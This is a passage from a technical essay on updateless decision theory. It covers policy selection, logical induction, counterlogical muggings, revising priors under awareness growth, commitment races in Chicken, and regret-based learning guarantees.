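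In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. Policy selection leads it to plant, provided that the inductor's early-stage beliefs leave open whether the agent exists. A designer could spoil this by including a fact about the agent among the inductor's starting assumptions, since the early-stage beliefs might then imply that the agent is already running.

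### When the early stage is too early or too late

Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" and gives no rule for choosing f. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the early stage doesn't reach day 100 until problem number 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰), and until then a reasoner that has barely begun to think chooses every policy. If f(n) is the square root of n, the early stage reaches day 1,000 by problem one million, but the agent then stops paying in any mugging whose digit the early stage can compute by that day. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously to pay in muggings with easier digits.

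It does improve on a prior that never changes. Because f(n) keeps growing, the early stage also learns, though much more slowly than the later one. It eventually learns whether any given digit is even, and the agent then stops paying for the sake of the other possibility. The agent therefore corrects its early mistakes eventually but loses some of its commitment power.

Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the beginning and deciding then how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognize muggings. Richard Ngo later asked why an earlier stage, at day f(f(n)), could not decide how to use the stage at day f(n). If f is the base-2 logarithm, a stage at about day 4 would then control the choice on problem one million. Soto replied that more stages give more protection against learning something too soon, but also let a very immature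 reasoner make more silly decisions.

Soto thinks adding stages can't solve the problem in general, for the same reason that no rule secures both benefits in every situation. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to find out what people intuitively think an agent should be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could hand control to beings its designers don't believe in, while one that is too updateful could miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents.

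Even with a good choice of f, the agent can't reconsider its policy once the early stage has chosen it, a limitation that *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* acknowledges. The policy might itself involve working out what other policies would do and imitating them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about its policy and still have no reason to modify itself.

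The other problem is called Troll Bridge. Staying on this side of a bridge is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses during one of its random experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing on purpose is safe. However, the agent can reason that if it could prove that crossing yields 0, it would cross only in experiments, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would yield 0. The agent has then proved that if "crossing yields 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing yields 0, and from then on it stays put except in experiments.

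A slower f delays this argument but doesn't prevent it. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested testing it on a market where a trader with 90 percent of the money wants to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the deductive process proved that crossing was bad, at least in a market where prices jump to 100 percent once a proof appears.

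### A prior over mathematics

Another approach was to find a better prior for UDT. *Universal Inductors* proposes a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of zeros and ones. Each position in a string can stand for a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that receives no theorems. Conditioning it on the theorems of some theory has the same effect as giving it the output of a deductive process. An agent could therefore treat theorems as ordinary UDT treats observations, and choose in advance how to respond to each set of them.

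This fails in the counterlogical mugging because a universal inductor is too good at recognizing patterns. A short program generates the digits of pi, so the inductor gives the string of those digits a fixed positive probability, perhaps one in a billion. The strings that match pi for the first N digits and later differ from it have a total probability that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Once that total is down to one in a trillion, an inductor that has seen N digits of pi assigns about 99.9 percent probability to the rest also matching pi. It can then predict a distant digit with near certainty without having received any theorem about it. The mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation, but a universal inductor's uncertainty is about which mathematical theory is true.

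*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that such an agent may still do very well. If it knows that the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying if the digit is even, since it expects never to have to pay. The predictor sees that it would have paid and gives it $1,000. If it knows that the digit is even, it refuses to pay and loses nothing. If odd and even digits are equally common, it gets $500 on average, compared with $450 for an agent that always pays when the digit is even.

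The agent gets this extra money only if the predictor doesn't change what the agent knows. To find out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even, the predictor might also change the agent's calculations so that they give an even result. The agent would then believe that the digit was even and refuse, and the predictor would pay it nothing.

But it may be impossible to make this change in isolation. A universal inductor contains traders that calculate pi by every efficient method, including some that use encrypted data and some that check their calculations for errors. To make all of them get one digit wrong, a predictor would have to alter related mathematical facts, then facts related to those, until it had altered all of mathematics.

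Suppose the predictor changes only the calculations it recognizes. Two agents might then behave identically in reality but receive different amounts, because one hides its calculations of pi better than the other. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, since it rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. The fairness assumptions in the tiling theorems exclude cases of this kind. The conclusion is strongest for a predictor that tampers with the agent's calculations, and weaker for one that simply tells a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even and records the answer.

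The same essay offers a positive rule: learn everything that the predictor would hold fixed, then choose a policy for the rest. For example, in a mugging with a $2 prize and a $1 payment, the agent receives the prize if a bit is 1, provided that it would have paid if the bit had been 0. The agent can first look at an auxiliary bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the main bit 75 percent of the time.

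An agent that always pays expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If the auxiliary bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. An agent that looks at the bit and pays only if it is 1 therefore expects ½ × $1.25, or about $0.63.

Looking at the auxiliary bit helps because the predictor keeps it the same when considering what the agent would have done. The proof is Good's theorem with policies in place of acts. Suppose the reward depends only on the policy the agent chooses after seeing the auxiliary information and on how the remaining uncertainty turns out. Then choosing the best policy separately for each piece of auxiliary information can't be worse than choosing one policy for all of them.

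To follow this rule, the agent has to know which facts a predictor will hold fixed, and these may differ between predictors. The proof also uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite apply to a logical inductor.

### Soto and Demski's framework

Soto and Demski returned to the problem in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023). One of the things they wanted was a tiling result. In the discussion of his 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto explains this as not needing commitments, meaning that an agent following the theory always acts as it would if it could bind itself. One reader thought this begged the question against sophisticated choice. Since a sophisticated agent carries out every plan it makes, the reader asked why it should matter that the agent would have made other plans if it could have bound itself.

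The framework starts with logical induction and adds conditions on the market's prices that make it possible to state a version of UDT. It also explores policy selection with several levels of delegation, similar to what Ngo later suggested. Demski and colleagues later judged this version of UDT "not a very good one", and the work produced no tiling theorem.

The framework also leaves open how fast the early stages should learn, and so which facts the agent should update on. Soto doubts that theory alone can settle this. He is fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent would never benefit from being able to commit, but he thinks complete updatelessness is a bad idea because it would trap the agent in its earliest beliefs. If he is right, an agent has to trade off tiling against learning from mathematics.

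### Treating beliefs as observations

The tiling theorems of 2025 concern agents with a well-defined list of possible observations. An agent still working out the mathematics has no such list, because its beliefs change as it thinks, even when it observes nothing. Demski and colleagues therefore suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy would assign an action to every possible set of beliefs.

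To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each list of prices it might end up with, but the sentences describing these lists are too long to have prices yet. Suppose it currently has prices for only three sentences, A, B and C. The sentence "the prices are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C" contains all three, so it is longer than any of them and has no price. A logical inductor has prices for more sentences each day, but never for one that describes all of its current prices.

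In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution called Bayesian logical induction. He divides sentences into "small" ones, which already have real prices on the market, and "large" ones, which don't. The logical induction criterion does not restrict the prices of large sentences, so he is free to set them. He chooses them so that each day's change in beliefs is the result of conditioning on a large sentence that states the new prices. There are two main requirements:

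- If the agent learns that tomorrow's price list is Q, its new probability for any sentence must be the price that Q gives it.
- Today's price for a sentence must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how probable each price list is.

Suppose today's price for "the digit is even" is 0.5 and tomorrow's price will be either 0.9 or 0.1. The agent must consider these equally likely, because today's price has to equal the expected value of tomorrow's price, and ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. Eisenstat rounds the prices so that only finitely many lists of prices are possible.

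This arrangement can limit the damage from a bad early prior. Suppose the early price for "the digit is even" is 0.99 for no good reason, and the later price is 0.01. If a quiz host asks about the digit, an updateless agent will answer "odd", because even its early prior gives "odd" a probability of 0.99 conditional on the later price being 0.01. But in the counterlogical mugging, the agent compares policies across both possibilities, so the early price still matters. Paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $100 = −$89, so the agent refuses. With a sensible early price of 0.5, it would pay.

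Eisenstat's requirements also allow some unreasonable beliefs. For example, an agent can satisfy them while being certain that tomorrow's prices will exactly match today's. Any change would then have probability zero, although the agent's small beliefs would probably imply that prices often change. Demski and colleagues conclude that large beliefs need further constraints.

They mention two conditions. Real-value coherence would require the expected value of A + B to equal the expected value of A plus the expected value of B. Universal instantiation, which Soto proposed, would require the agent to believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the instance is a long sentence. For example, suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that every agent who would pay in a certain kind of mugging receives $1,000 when the digit is odd. It would then have to be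 at least 90 percent sure of this for an agent whose entire price list appears in the sentence. UDT needs such beliefs because it rates an action by what would follow if the agent responded that way to a particular list of prices.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let them adapt UDT 1.0 and prove more realistic tiling results. They would also like the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that helps, but they don't yet know how to guarantee this.

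### Updating on calculations but not on observations

An agent can avoid these difficulties by updating on calculations but not on observations, a compromise that a reader proposed in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. The compromise costs the agent $450 on average in each counterlogical mugging.

The reader thought the agent could sometimes avoid this loss by committing itself, for instance by building another agent that would pay. Soto replied that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one.

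Agent Simulates Predictor is an exception to the reader's claim that the compromise never discourages an agent from thinking. The agent learns what is in box B by calculating what the predictor will do. If it updates on the result, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so it would have done better not to simulate the predictor. But if it learned the same fact by looking into an open box, it would take only B and get $1,000,000.

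This example also shows why the line between calculation and observation matters. An agent might calculate a digit of pi, read it in a printed table or see it on a calculator. The last two involve observation, but what the agent learns is still a mathematical fact. Soto cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* argues that there is no sharp boundary between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world.

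The reader saw no such difficulty, since a designer can specify which information comes through an observation channel and which comes from internal calculation. Another reader added that unlimited computing power would settle any question about a digit of pi but would not reveal how a coin had landed. Soto also worried that different agents might draw the line between the two kinds of information in different places, and the first reader answered that the agents could discuss the unclear cases with one another.

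Soto thought it unlikely that rival superintelligent agents would all give up the advantages of committing before thinking, especially if they began with very different priors. He also thought almost all deliberation would probably be safe in practice.

The game of Chicken shows why the compromise might not last. Suppose everyone starts out thinking first, and two agents who think first always coordinate and swerve, so each gets 0. An agent that visibly commits without thinking gets 1 against one that thinks first, which gives way and gets −1. Two agents that both commit get −10 each. If a share s of the population commits, an agent that thinks first expects −s, and one that commits expects (1 − s) − 10s. Committing is better while s is below one tenth, so agents have a reason to abandon the compromise until a tenth of them have done so. Everyone then expects −0.1, which is worse than the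 0 they would get if they had all kept thinking first.

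## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

A prior can also go wrong by leaving a possibility out. If a driver is certain that every rival is one of two kinds, she remains certain after conditioning on anything she sees, so a third kind that occurs to her later gets no probability. Coming to conceive of a new possibility is called awareness growth. Macé and colleagues give the example of discovering a crucial rule of a board game halfway through playing it.

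An updateless agent may choose a policy and then become aware of something that would have changed its choice. This problem is worst in commitment races, where agents commit before they have had much time to think. Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed in 2023 that the agent should work out the prior it ought to have had and follow the policy that is best by that prior, still without conditioning on its evidence.

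### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé and colleagues call the moment from whose standpoint the agent became updateless "time 0". They distinguish three ways of being updateless after that:

- A **closed-minded** agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its current policy.
- An **ex-ante optimal open-minded** agent replaces its prior whenever its awareness grows. The new prior covers everything it can now conceive of, and gives each possibility the probability that, by its present lights, it should have had at time 0. The agent then follows the best policy by that prior, choosing among those that agree with what it has already done.
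- An **unexploitable open-minded** agent does the same, unless revising its policy would let an adversary gain by making it aware of things. In that case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before.

Suppose the walker with the umbrella had never thought of hail. If she is closed-minded, she keeps following the forecast as she had planned, even after she thinks of it. An open-minded walker of either kind would reconsider, because nobody gains by making her think of hail.

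Closed-mindedness avoids changes of plan, but it isn't always possible. If a newly discovered rule forbids the action the policy prescribes, the agent needs a fallback, such as the permitted policy closest to the old one.

### A rival who dares regardless

The variants give different results in a game of Chicken in which the rival moves first and the driver sees his move. Like the adaptive rival described earlier, he predicts her whole policy perfectly and replies to it. She gets 1 if her policy is always to dare and −1 if it is to swerve when he dares, so she adopts the first policy.

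Then the predictor dares. It occurs to her that some predictors may dare whatever they foresee, a possibility she had never considered. Let p be the probability that her revised prior gives to this stubborn type. With the payoffs used for Chicken so far, her two policies are worth:

- always dare: 1 × (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p
- swerve if he dares: −1.

Of these two policies, always daring is better only if p is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Macé and colleagues put the threshold at one tenth, because they count the case where the predictor yields as worth 0 instead of 1. (The calculation also leaves out mixed policies, such as daring one time in ten.)

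Suppose she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely. The variants then give these results:

| Driver | When the predictor dares | Against the normal type | Against the stubborn type | Average by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Ex-ante optimal open-minded | Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable open-minded | Dares | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |

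If she instead settles on a p of 0.05, all three kinds of driver dare. Always daring has an expected value of 0.45 under the revised prior, so the open-minded driver has no reason to change her policy. She can work out that she is facing the stubborn type, since the normal type would have foreseen her daring and swerved, but she dares anyway and gets −10. An updateful driver would swerve at any value of p, because once the predictor has dared, swerving gives −1 and daring gives −10. Open-minded updatelessness therefore keeps both the advantages and the drawbacks of commitment, and changes only the prior the agent uses to weigh them.

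Macé and colleagues count a predictor who always dares as stubborn, even if he does so by mistake or because he evolved to like collisions. Such a predictor may sound contrived, but they think bargaining offers more realistic cases, in which the other party has committed to a standard of fairness that the agent had never thought of.

### When others control what the agent thinks of

The normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded driver. He foresees what she will do both before and after she thinks of the stubborn type. If she would swerve after thinking of it, he dares in order to make her think of it. He gets 1 and she gets −1, whereas he would have swerved against a closed-minded driver.

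Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best move increases the agent's awareness and leaves the agent worse off against that adversary than its earlier policy would have. Both outcomes are measured from the agent's new standpoint. They show that no agent can always be both unexploitable and ex-ante optimal. An agent that swerves is exploitable when p is one half, but swerving is also the better policy over both types of predictor.

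They prefer the ex-ante optimal version because the unexploitable one sacrifices too much to avoid exploitation. In the table, the driver gives up an average of 3.5, calculated with her own revised prior, so that the normal predictor can't manipulate her.

One reader of the post objected that any way of revoking a commitment throws away value. On this view, a driver who knows her list of rivals may be incomplete should allow for it when she commits, perhaps by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the types she has thought of is correct. The reply was that a catch-all might well prevent some hasty commitments but doesn't tell the driver what to do once she thinks of a specific new type. It is also hard to use, because she must estimate how each policy would do against rivals she can't describe.

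An open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded. According to Macé and colleagues, this requires at least one of three conditions: open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent expects open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents. For example, rivals may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. They left a rigorous treatment for later work, so their proposal has no tiling result.

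### Cohesive decision theory

Another reader noticed that the proposal resembles cohesive decision theory, which the philosopher Christopher Meacham put forward in 2010. In Meacham's theory, a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent works out which comprehensive strategy is best according to its initial probabilities, then takes the act that strategy assigns to its current problem. It therefore acts as it would have committed itself to act at the start, even though it never made that commitment.

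The results depend heavily on what the initial probabilities include. In Newcomb's problem with both boxes open, an agent that follows EDT and can bind itself before seeing the boxes commits to taking only box B, and usually finds a million dollars there. Meacham considers an agent whose initial probabilities already include the contents of the boxes. This agent takes both, because it never expected taking one box to make it rich.

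Meacham's original theory doesn't deal with awareness growth, though he later applied the idea of initial probabilities to it. In the discussion of the open-minded proposal, one suggestion was to read initial probabilities as those the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware. On this reading, they change whenever the agent's awareness grows, and the best strategy may change with them. But it is hard to say what these probabilities are.

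### Why there is no agreed rule

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. In refinement, the agent divides a possibility it already had in mind, for instance by learning that there are two kinds of liberal. In expansion, it discovers a possibility outside its old list, as the driver did. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, examines possible rules for both cases and finds none satisfactory.

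The best-known candidate is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed. It requires the agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities. If you thought your friend Jan equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then conceive of leftists, you must still consider the first three equally likely. You might give leftist 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, or leftist 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, because the rule doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. It gives no guidance in the Chicken example, because the driver had only one type in mind, so there are no ratios to preserve.

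Even the ratios between your old probabilities can be wrong. The philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines that you are staying with your friend Bob and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is either Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord, and that the two are equally likely. "The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" therefore have the same probability. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep those two probabilities equal, you must give zero probability to the singer being the other tenant.

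Pettigrew adds an example that counts against a more careful version of the rule. You begin by assigning a probability of a third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, because you have no information. You then learn that there are two sorts of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably decide that you would have given each of the four positions a quarter if you had known of them from the start. But this makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, when the two were equally likely before.

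He reasons about Jan as an open-minded agent is supposed to, and his prior depends heavily on how he happens to divide up the possibilities. If a driver splits the stubborn type into the reckless and the principled, and gives each the same weight as the normal type, p is two thirds instead of one half.

Pettigrew then takes six arguments that all support conditioning on new evidence and asks what each implies when it is awareness that grows. They no longer agree:

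- Some of them compare plans for changing one's beliefs, and rate each plan by its expected utility under the prior. To rate a plan for awareness growth, the prior would have to cover the ways in which awareness might grow, and an agent that can list those ways is already aware of the possibilities. These arguments therefore permit any new probabilities whatever.
- Others show that you can avoid a certain loss only if your present probabilities are an average of those you might move to. Suppose you give "Jan is on the left" a probability of one half. You could plan to lower it to 5/12 on hearing of one new distinction and raise it to 7/12 on hearing of another, however little sense either change makes. Since an opposite change can always balance the one you made, the requirement never rules out a single change.
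- The remaining arguments use the old prior to choose its replacement. In refinement, they require every old probability to stay the same, which conflicts with the example of the two sorts of liberal. In expansion, they require nothing, because the old prior doesn't cover all the possibilities.

Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains the response to awareness growth much less than the response to evidence. He thinks a prior has authority over an agent only while the agent still sees the world through it, and that becoming aware of a new possibility can end this. A betting argument gives one reason to give up the prior. Suppose you assign a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You would then pay £1 for a bet on each possibility that returns £3 if it is true. Once you realise that Jan may be a leftist, you can see that the three bets together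 might lose you £3 and can't win you anything.

Philosophers who think that each body of evidence permits only one rational set of probabilities avoid the problem in principle, but they still have to say what those probabilities are. Macé and colleagues treat the method of choosing priors as an input to their theory. Without an agreed method, one driver may choose a p of 0.05 and another 0.5, and the two will do opposite things even though both have applied the theory correctly.

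### What it costs to change one's model

If an agent changes its probabilities by anything other than conditioning, a bookmaker who knows how they will change can offer it a "Dutch book", a set of bets that it will accept one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. This is a standard objection to such changes, but Weinstein (2012) shows in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that the damage is small if the changes are rare.

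His decision-maker begins with a model, such as the belief that a coin is fair and its flips are independent. Under that model, the next flip has a 50% chance of heads even after 100 heads in a row. A broader prior that allows for biased coins would account for the run of heads, but not for a long alternating sequence of heads and tails. The decision-maker can't list every pattern beforehand, so he keeps a simple model and replaces it when the data don't seem to fit it.

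Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance of seeing something that would make him change his model. The change would raise his probability of heads on the next flip from 0.5 to 0.9. A bookmaker can exploit this as follows:

1. At the start, the decision-maker sells a ticket that pays $100 if the surprise occurs and the next flip is heads. By his initial probabilities, a fair price is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 = $2.50.
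2. If the surprise occurs, he changes his model and buys the ticket back for $90. He is now down $87.50. If it doesn't occur, he is up $2.50.
3. At the start, he also accepts a fair side bet that wins him $85.50 if the surprise occurs and costs him $4.50 if it doesn't.

He loses $2 either way. Weinstein proves that such a certain loss can never exceed the initial probability of a change of model multiplied by the most the bettor can lose on bets made after the change. Here, that limit is 5 percent of $90, or $4.50. If the bettor never risks more than $100 after a change, no bookmaker can be certain of taking more than $5 from him.

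Under the initial probabilities, every bet accepted before a change has an expected value of at least zero. Bets made after a change matter only if a change occurs, so they lower the expected total by at most the limit. A guaranteed loss can't exceed the expected loss, so it can't exceed the limit.

To use the result, the decision-maker has to keep the probability of changing his model low without knowing in advance what he will find suspicious. Weinstein suggests that when he begins to suspect a pattern, he should specify which future observations would confirm it and change his model only if they occur. For example, someone who suspects that a coin is alternating might require six more alternating flips, which have a probability of 1/64 if the coin is fair. Three such plans would keep the probability of a change below 5 percent. Waiting for something improbable isn't enough, because every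 particular sequence of 100 flips is improbable.

This answers the complaint that an agent who doesn't condition perfectly will lose money to anyone who notices. But the result limits only losses that occur whatever happens, and it assumes that the initial model gives every possible sequence of observations some probability. The driver in Chicken breaks that assumption, because she gave the predictor's daring a probability of zero. A predictor who sees that daring will change the driver's mind can make the change happen every time, however rare the driver expects such changes to be, and the driver then gets −1 where a closed-minded driver would get 1.

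### Making an agent aware on purpose

Kokotajlo, who described commitment races, doubted that open-mindedness does much to stop them. If agents keep revising their priors as they become aware of strange strategies, each agent can influence the others by adopting one. When the others discover it, they will include it in their priors, perhaps with a substantial probability, and they may then wish they had chosen a policy of giving in. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, as in the original race.

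Macé and colleagues accept that their preferred agent is exploitable. If the driver endorses her revised prior and rejects policies that are worse according to it, she has to accept that she will sometimes be exploited. In the discussion, their side asked why this was objectionable, since a driver who had known of the stubborn type from the start, and had given it the same probability, would also have chosen to swerve, and the normal predictor would have exploited her too. Kokotajlo asked how that was any better than ordinary exploitation, in which someone threatens you because they have found out that you give in to threats.

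His opponents answered that an open-minded agent can safely go on thinking. Agents in a race may act on a foolish prior because they fear what they would learn by improving it. But if an agent will judge its policies by the prior it would have had with full awareness, others gain only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know anyway.

This answer is right as long as the threat doesn't change the probability the agent assigns to threats of that kind. Suppose a driver would assign stubborn predictors a probability of 5 percent if she considered them calmly, but assigns them 30 percent after watching a predictor dare. At 5 percent she keeps her policy of daring, and a normal predictor who foresees this swerves. At 30 percent always daring is worth −2.3, so she swerves, which gives a normal predictor a reason to dare. When she reconstructs her prior, she must therefore leave out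 the fact that she saw the predictor dare, even though seeing it made her think of stubborn predictors.

Kokotajlo saw that a reconstructed prior might be harder to influence than one updated in the usual way, because seeing a strategy used doesn't change the prior if the agent has already thought of that strategy. He wanted to know how much of the problem this removes, but was sure it doesn't remove all of it. He also suspected that the same problem arises when agents reason rather than observe, since they build up their hypotheses gradually and rivals can anticipate that too. The proposal doesn't explain how to choose priors over mathematical claims, which its defenders treated as a problem for every theory that needs such priors.

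### Requiring the agent to learn eventually

Demski's 2024 defence of open-minded UDT starts from a different question, when an updateless agent learns at all, but reaches a similar position. In his repeated mugging, a single coin toss decides whether the agent is asked to pay $100 every week or receives $10,000 every week. If it loses the toss, an agent with a fixed prior pays forever. Demski suggests that readers who find this acceptable imagine a digit of pi in place of the coin, and ask whether the other answer still feels like a real possibility after years of payments.

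He states two conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the probabilities it would have after updating on what it sees in week 1, week 2 and so on.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones that UDT would recommend with Pₙ as the prior.
- **Eventual Learning:** in week t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and eventually passes every number.

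Learning-UDT requires the agent's later decisions to be best under all of these priors, including the original. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, then under each prior the agent should pay in every week whose coin that prior doesn't yet cover. An agent that always pays therefore meets the requirement, and one that always refuses does not. If there is only a single coin, paying every week is best under P₀ and refusing every week is best under P₁, so no behaviour can satisfy both.

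The condition therefore mainly restricts the prior. It excludes priors in which one possibility can forever influence what the agent should do in another, as lizard worlds and nosy neighbours do. An agent whose prior meets the condition will eventually act on everything it has learned and still follow UDT by its original prior. But the condition allows any behaviour at first and sets no deadline, so an agent can meet it and still refuse to pay in a mugging that happens once. Demski left open whether any prior meets the condition and is also broad enough to learn about many kinds of problem.

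An agent with any prior can satisfy Eventual Learning by updating late. Suppose it uses the probabilities it would have had ten weeks ago. If the coin is new each week, the agent pays every time, because those probabilities don't yet take the current coin into account. If the predictor keeps using the same coin, the agent pays ten times and then stops. By its original prior, those ten payments have an expected value of 10 × $4,950 = $49,500, and the most it can lose is $1,000.

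The delay also limits how long the agent can keep a commitment. If a predictor announces the result and waits eleven weeks before asking for money, the agent won't pay, so the predictor wouldn't have paid the agent after the other result either. Before the toss, the agent would like to commit to paying even after such a wait. Eventual Learning also allows an agent that updates on everything immediately and never pays. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

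He also sketches a way to justify paying only some of the time. Suppose the predictor comes five times, and the agent has $500 to start with whichever way the coin lands. Instead of adding up the two sides' expected gains, imagine that they bargain, with each getting nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is then the row with the largest product:

| Times the agent pays | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product (millions) |
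|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. Demski admits that this reasoning is loose, since the side that pays gets nothing in return and so has no reason to bargain. He imagines the deal as part of a larger one among many hypotheses.

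### Being unsure which prior is right

A defender of UDT can reply that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. This reply is supported by a result that, by an agent's own calculations, the most useful beliefs to have are usually the ones it already has. Demski answers that the result applies only to alternative beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs.

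The defender then replies that Alice should treat Bob's beliefs as evidence. If she trusts him completely, she adopts whatever probability he turns out to have, which is ordinary conditioning and doesn't require changing her prior. But to plan for this beforehand, she would need to assign a probability to every set of beliefs Bob might have, and her own beliefs may not be able to represent them all. An agent that can't list the ways its awareness might grow has the same problem.

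Demski then imagines that people have discovered exactly what humans value and can build an AI that follows UDT, but still have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds that nobody believes in. They would like to give it their own prior, but they don't know exactly what that is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and that acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski concludes that people are in the same position as the AI, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. They should therefore be updateful about this question, in his view, even if they are updateless about coins.

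His conclusion goes further than the driver's case, since an agent might reconsider its prior without thinking of any new possibility. Macé and colleagues allow for this in the original proposal, saying that an agent should perhaps also revise its prior when it discovers better principles for choosing one.

Soto thought the trade-off remained, because a rival could punish an agent for updating on "which beliefs I endorse" as easily as for any other kind of learning. If the agent changes its prior and therefore eventually stops paying in the repeated mugging, it loses what it would have gained by continuing to pay.

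Demski was willing to assume that nobody punishes this kind of update, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when someone does. He also pointed out that an agent that pays some of the time keeps part of the gain without sacrificing too much after either result. Soto replied that this only spreads the choice over many decisions, since each week the agent still either acts on what it knows or does not. Demski saw no conflict between the two claims, because his was about what the agent achieves over the whole series. Soto thought researchers would learn more by studying people's actual priors and surroundings than by looking for a general rule.

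## Learning algorithms with performance guarantees

A learning theorist picks a limited set of environments and asks whether one algorithm will eventually do nearly as well as the best policy in whichever of them is real. Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, argues in the opening post of *UDT1.01* that work on UDT stalled because it didn't restrict the environments this way. If an environment can respond to an agent's whole policy, then for every policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes any departure from it, so no agent can learn to do well in all these environments.

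One might object that an agent has already updated if it finds out which kind of environment it is in. Appel replies that UDT relies on just as many facts about the environment, all of which its designers put into the prior without explaining where they came from.

### Regret and traps

An agent's regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for its actual environment, minus the agent's own expected total reward. An agent that makes the same mistake forever has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. If regret is √T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the average keeps falling. A set of environments is learnable if one algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T in all of them.

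*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple set of two environments that is not learnable. In the first, a certain opening move sends the agent to Heaven forever and any other move sends it to Hell. In the second, the results are reversed. Suppose each turn is worth 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Over T turns, an agent that makes the move with probability x has an expected regret of (1 − x)T in the first environment and xT in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them. The opening move is a trap, a step whose damage later learning can't undo. The same post calls traps a big open question for learning theory because the real world is full of them, most notably death.

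Most guarantees therefore assume that there are no traps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) assumes that environments are "value-stable", which roughly means that an agent can return to the best long-run average reward soon enough after any run of mistakes. For any countable class of such environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every member.

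A fact can also be a trap, called an information trap, if learning it leaves the agent worse off because the agent will act on it and can't go back to choosing as if it didn't know. Suppose a predictor repeats the counterlogical mugging every week with the same digit of pi. An updating agent that has computed the digit and found it even will refuse to pay every week, and nothing it learns later will restore its earlier uncertainty.

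An updateless agent still has this problem if it is judged by regret. Its regret is $100 a week if it always pays and the digit is even, and $1,000 a week if it always refuses and the digit is odd. No policy keeps regret low in both worlds, just as no opening move is safe in both Heaven-or-Hell environments. If a new coin is flipped every week, there is only one world to learn about. Paying earns an average of $450 a week in that world, and the only difficulty is whether a learner will find this out.

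### What ordinary learners settle on

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A value-based agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

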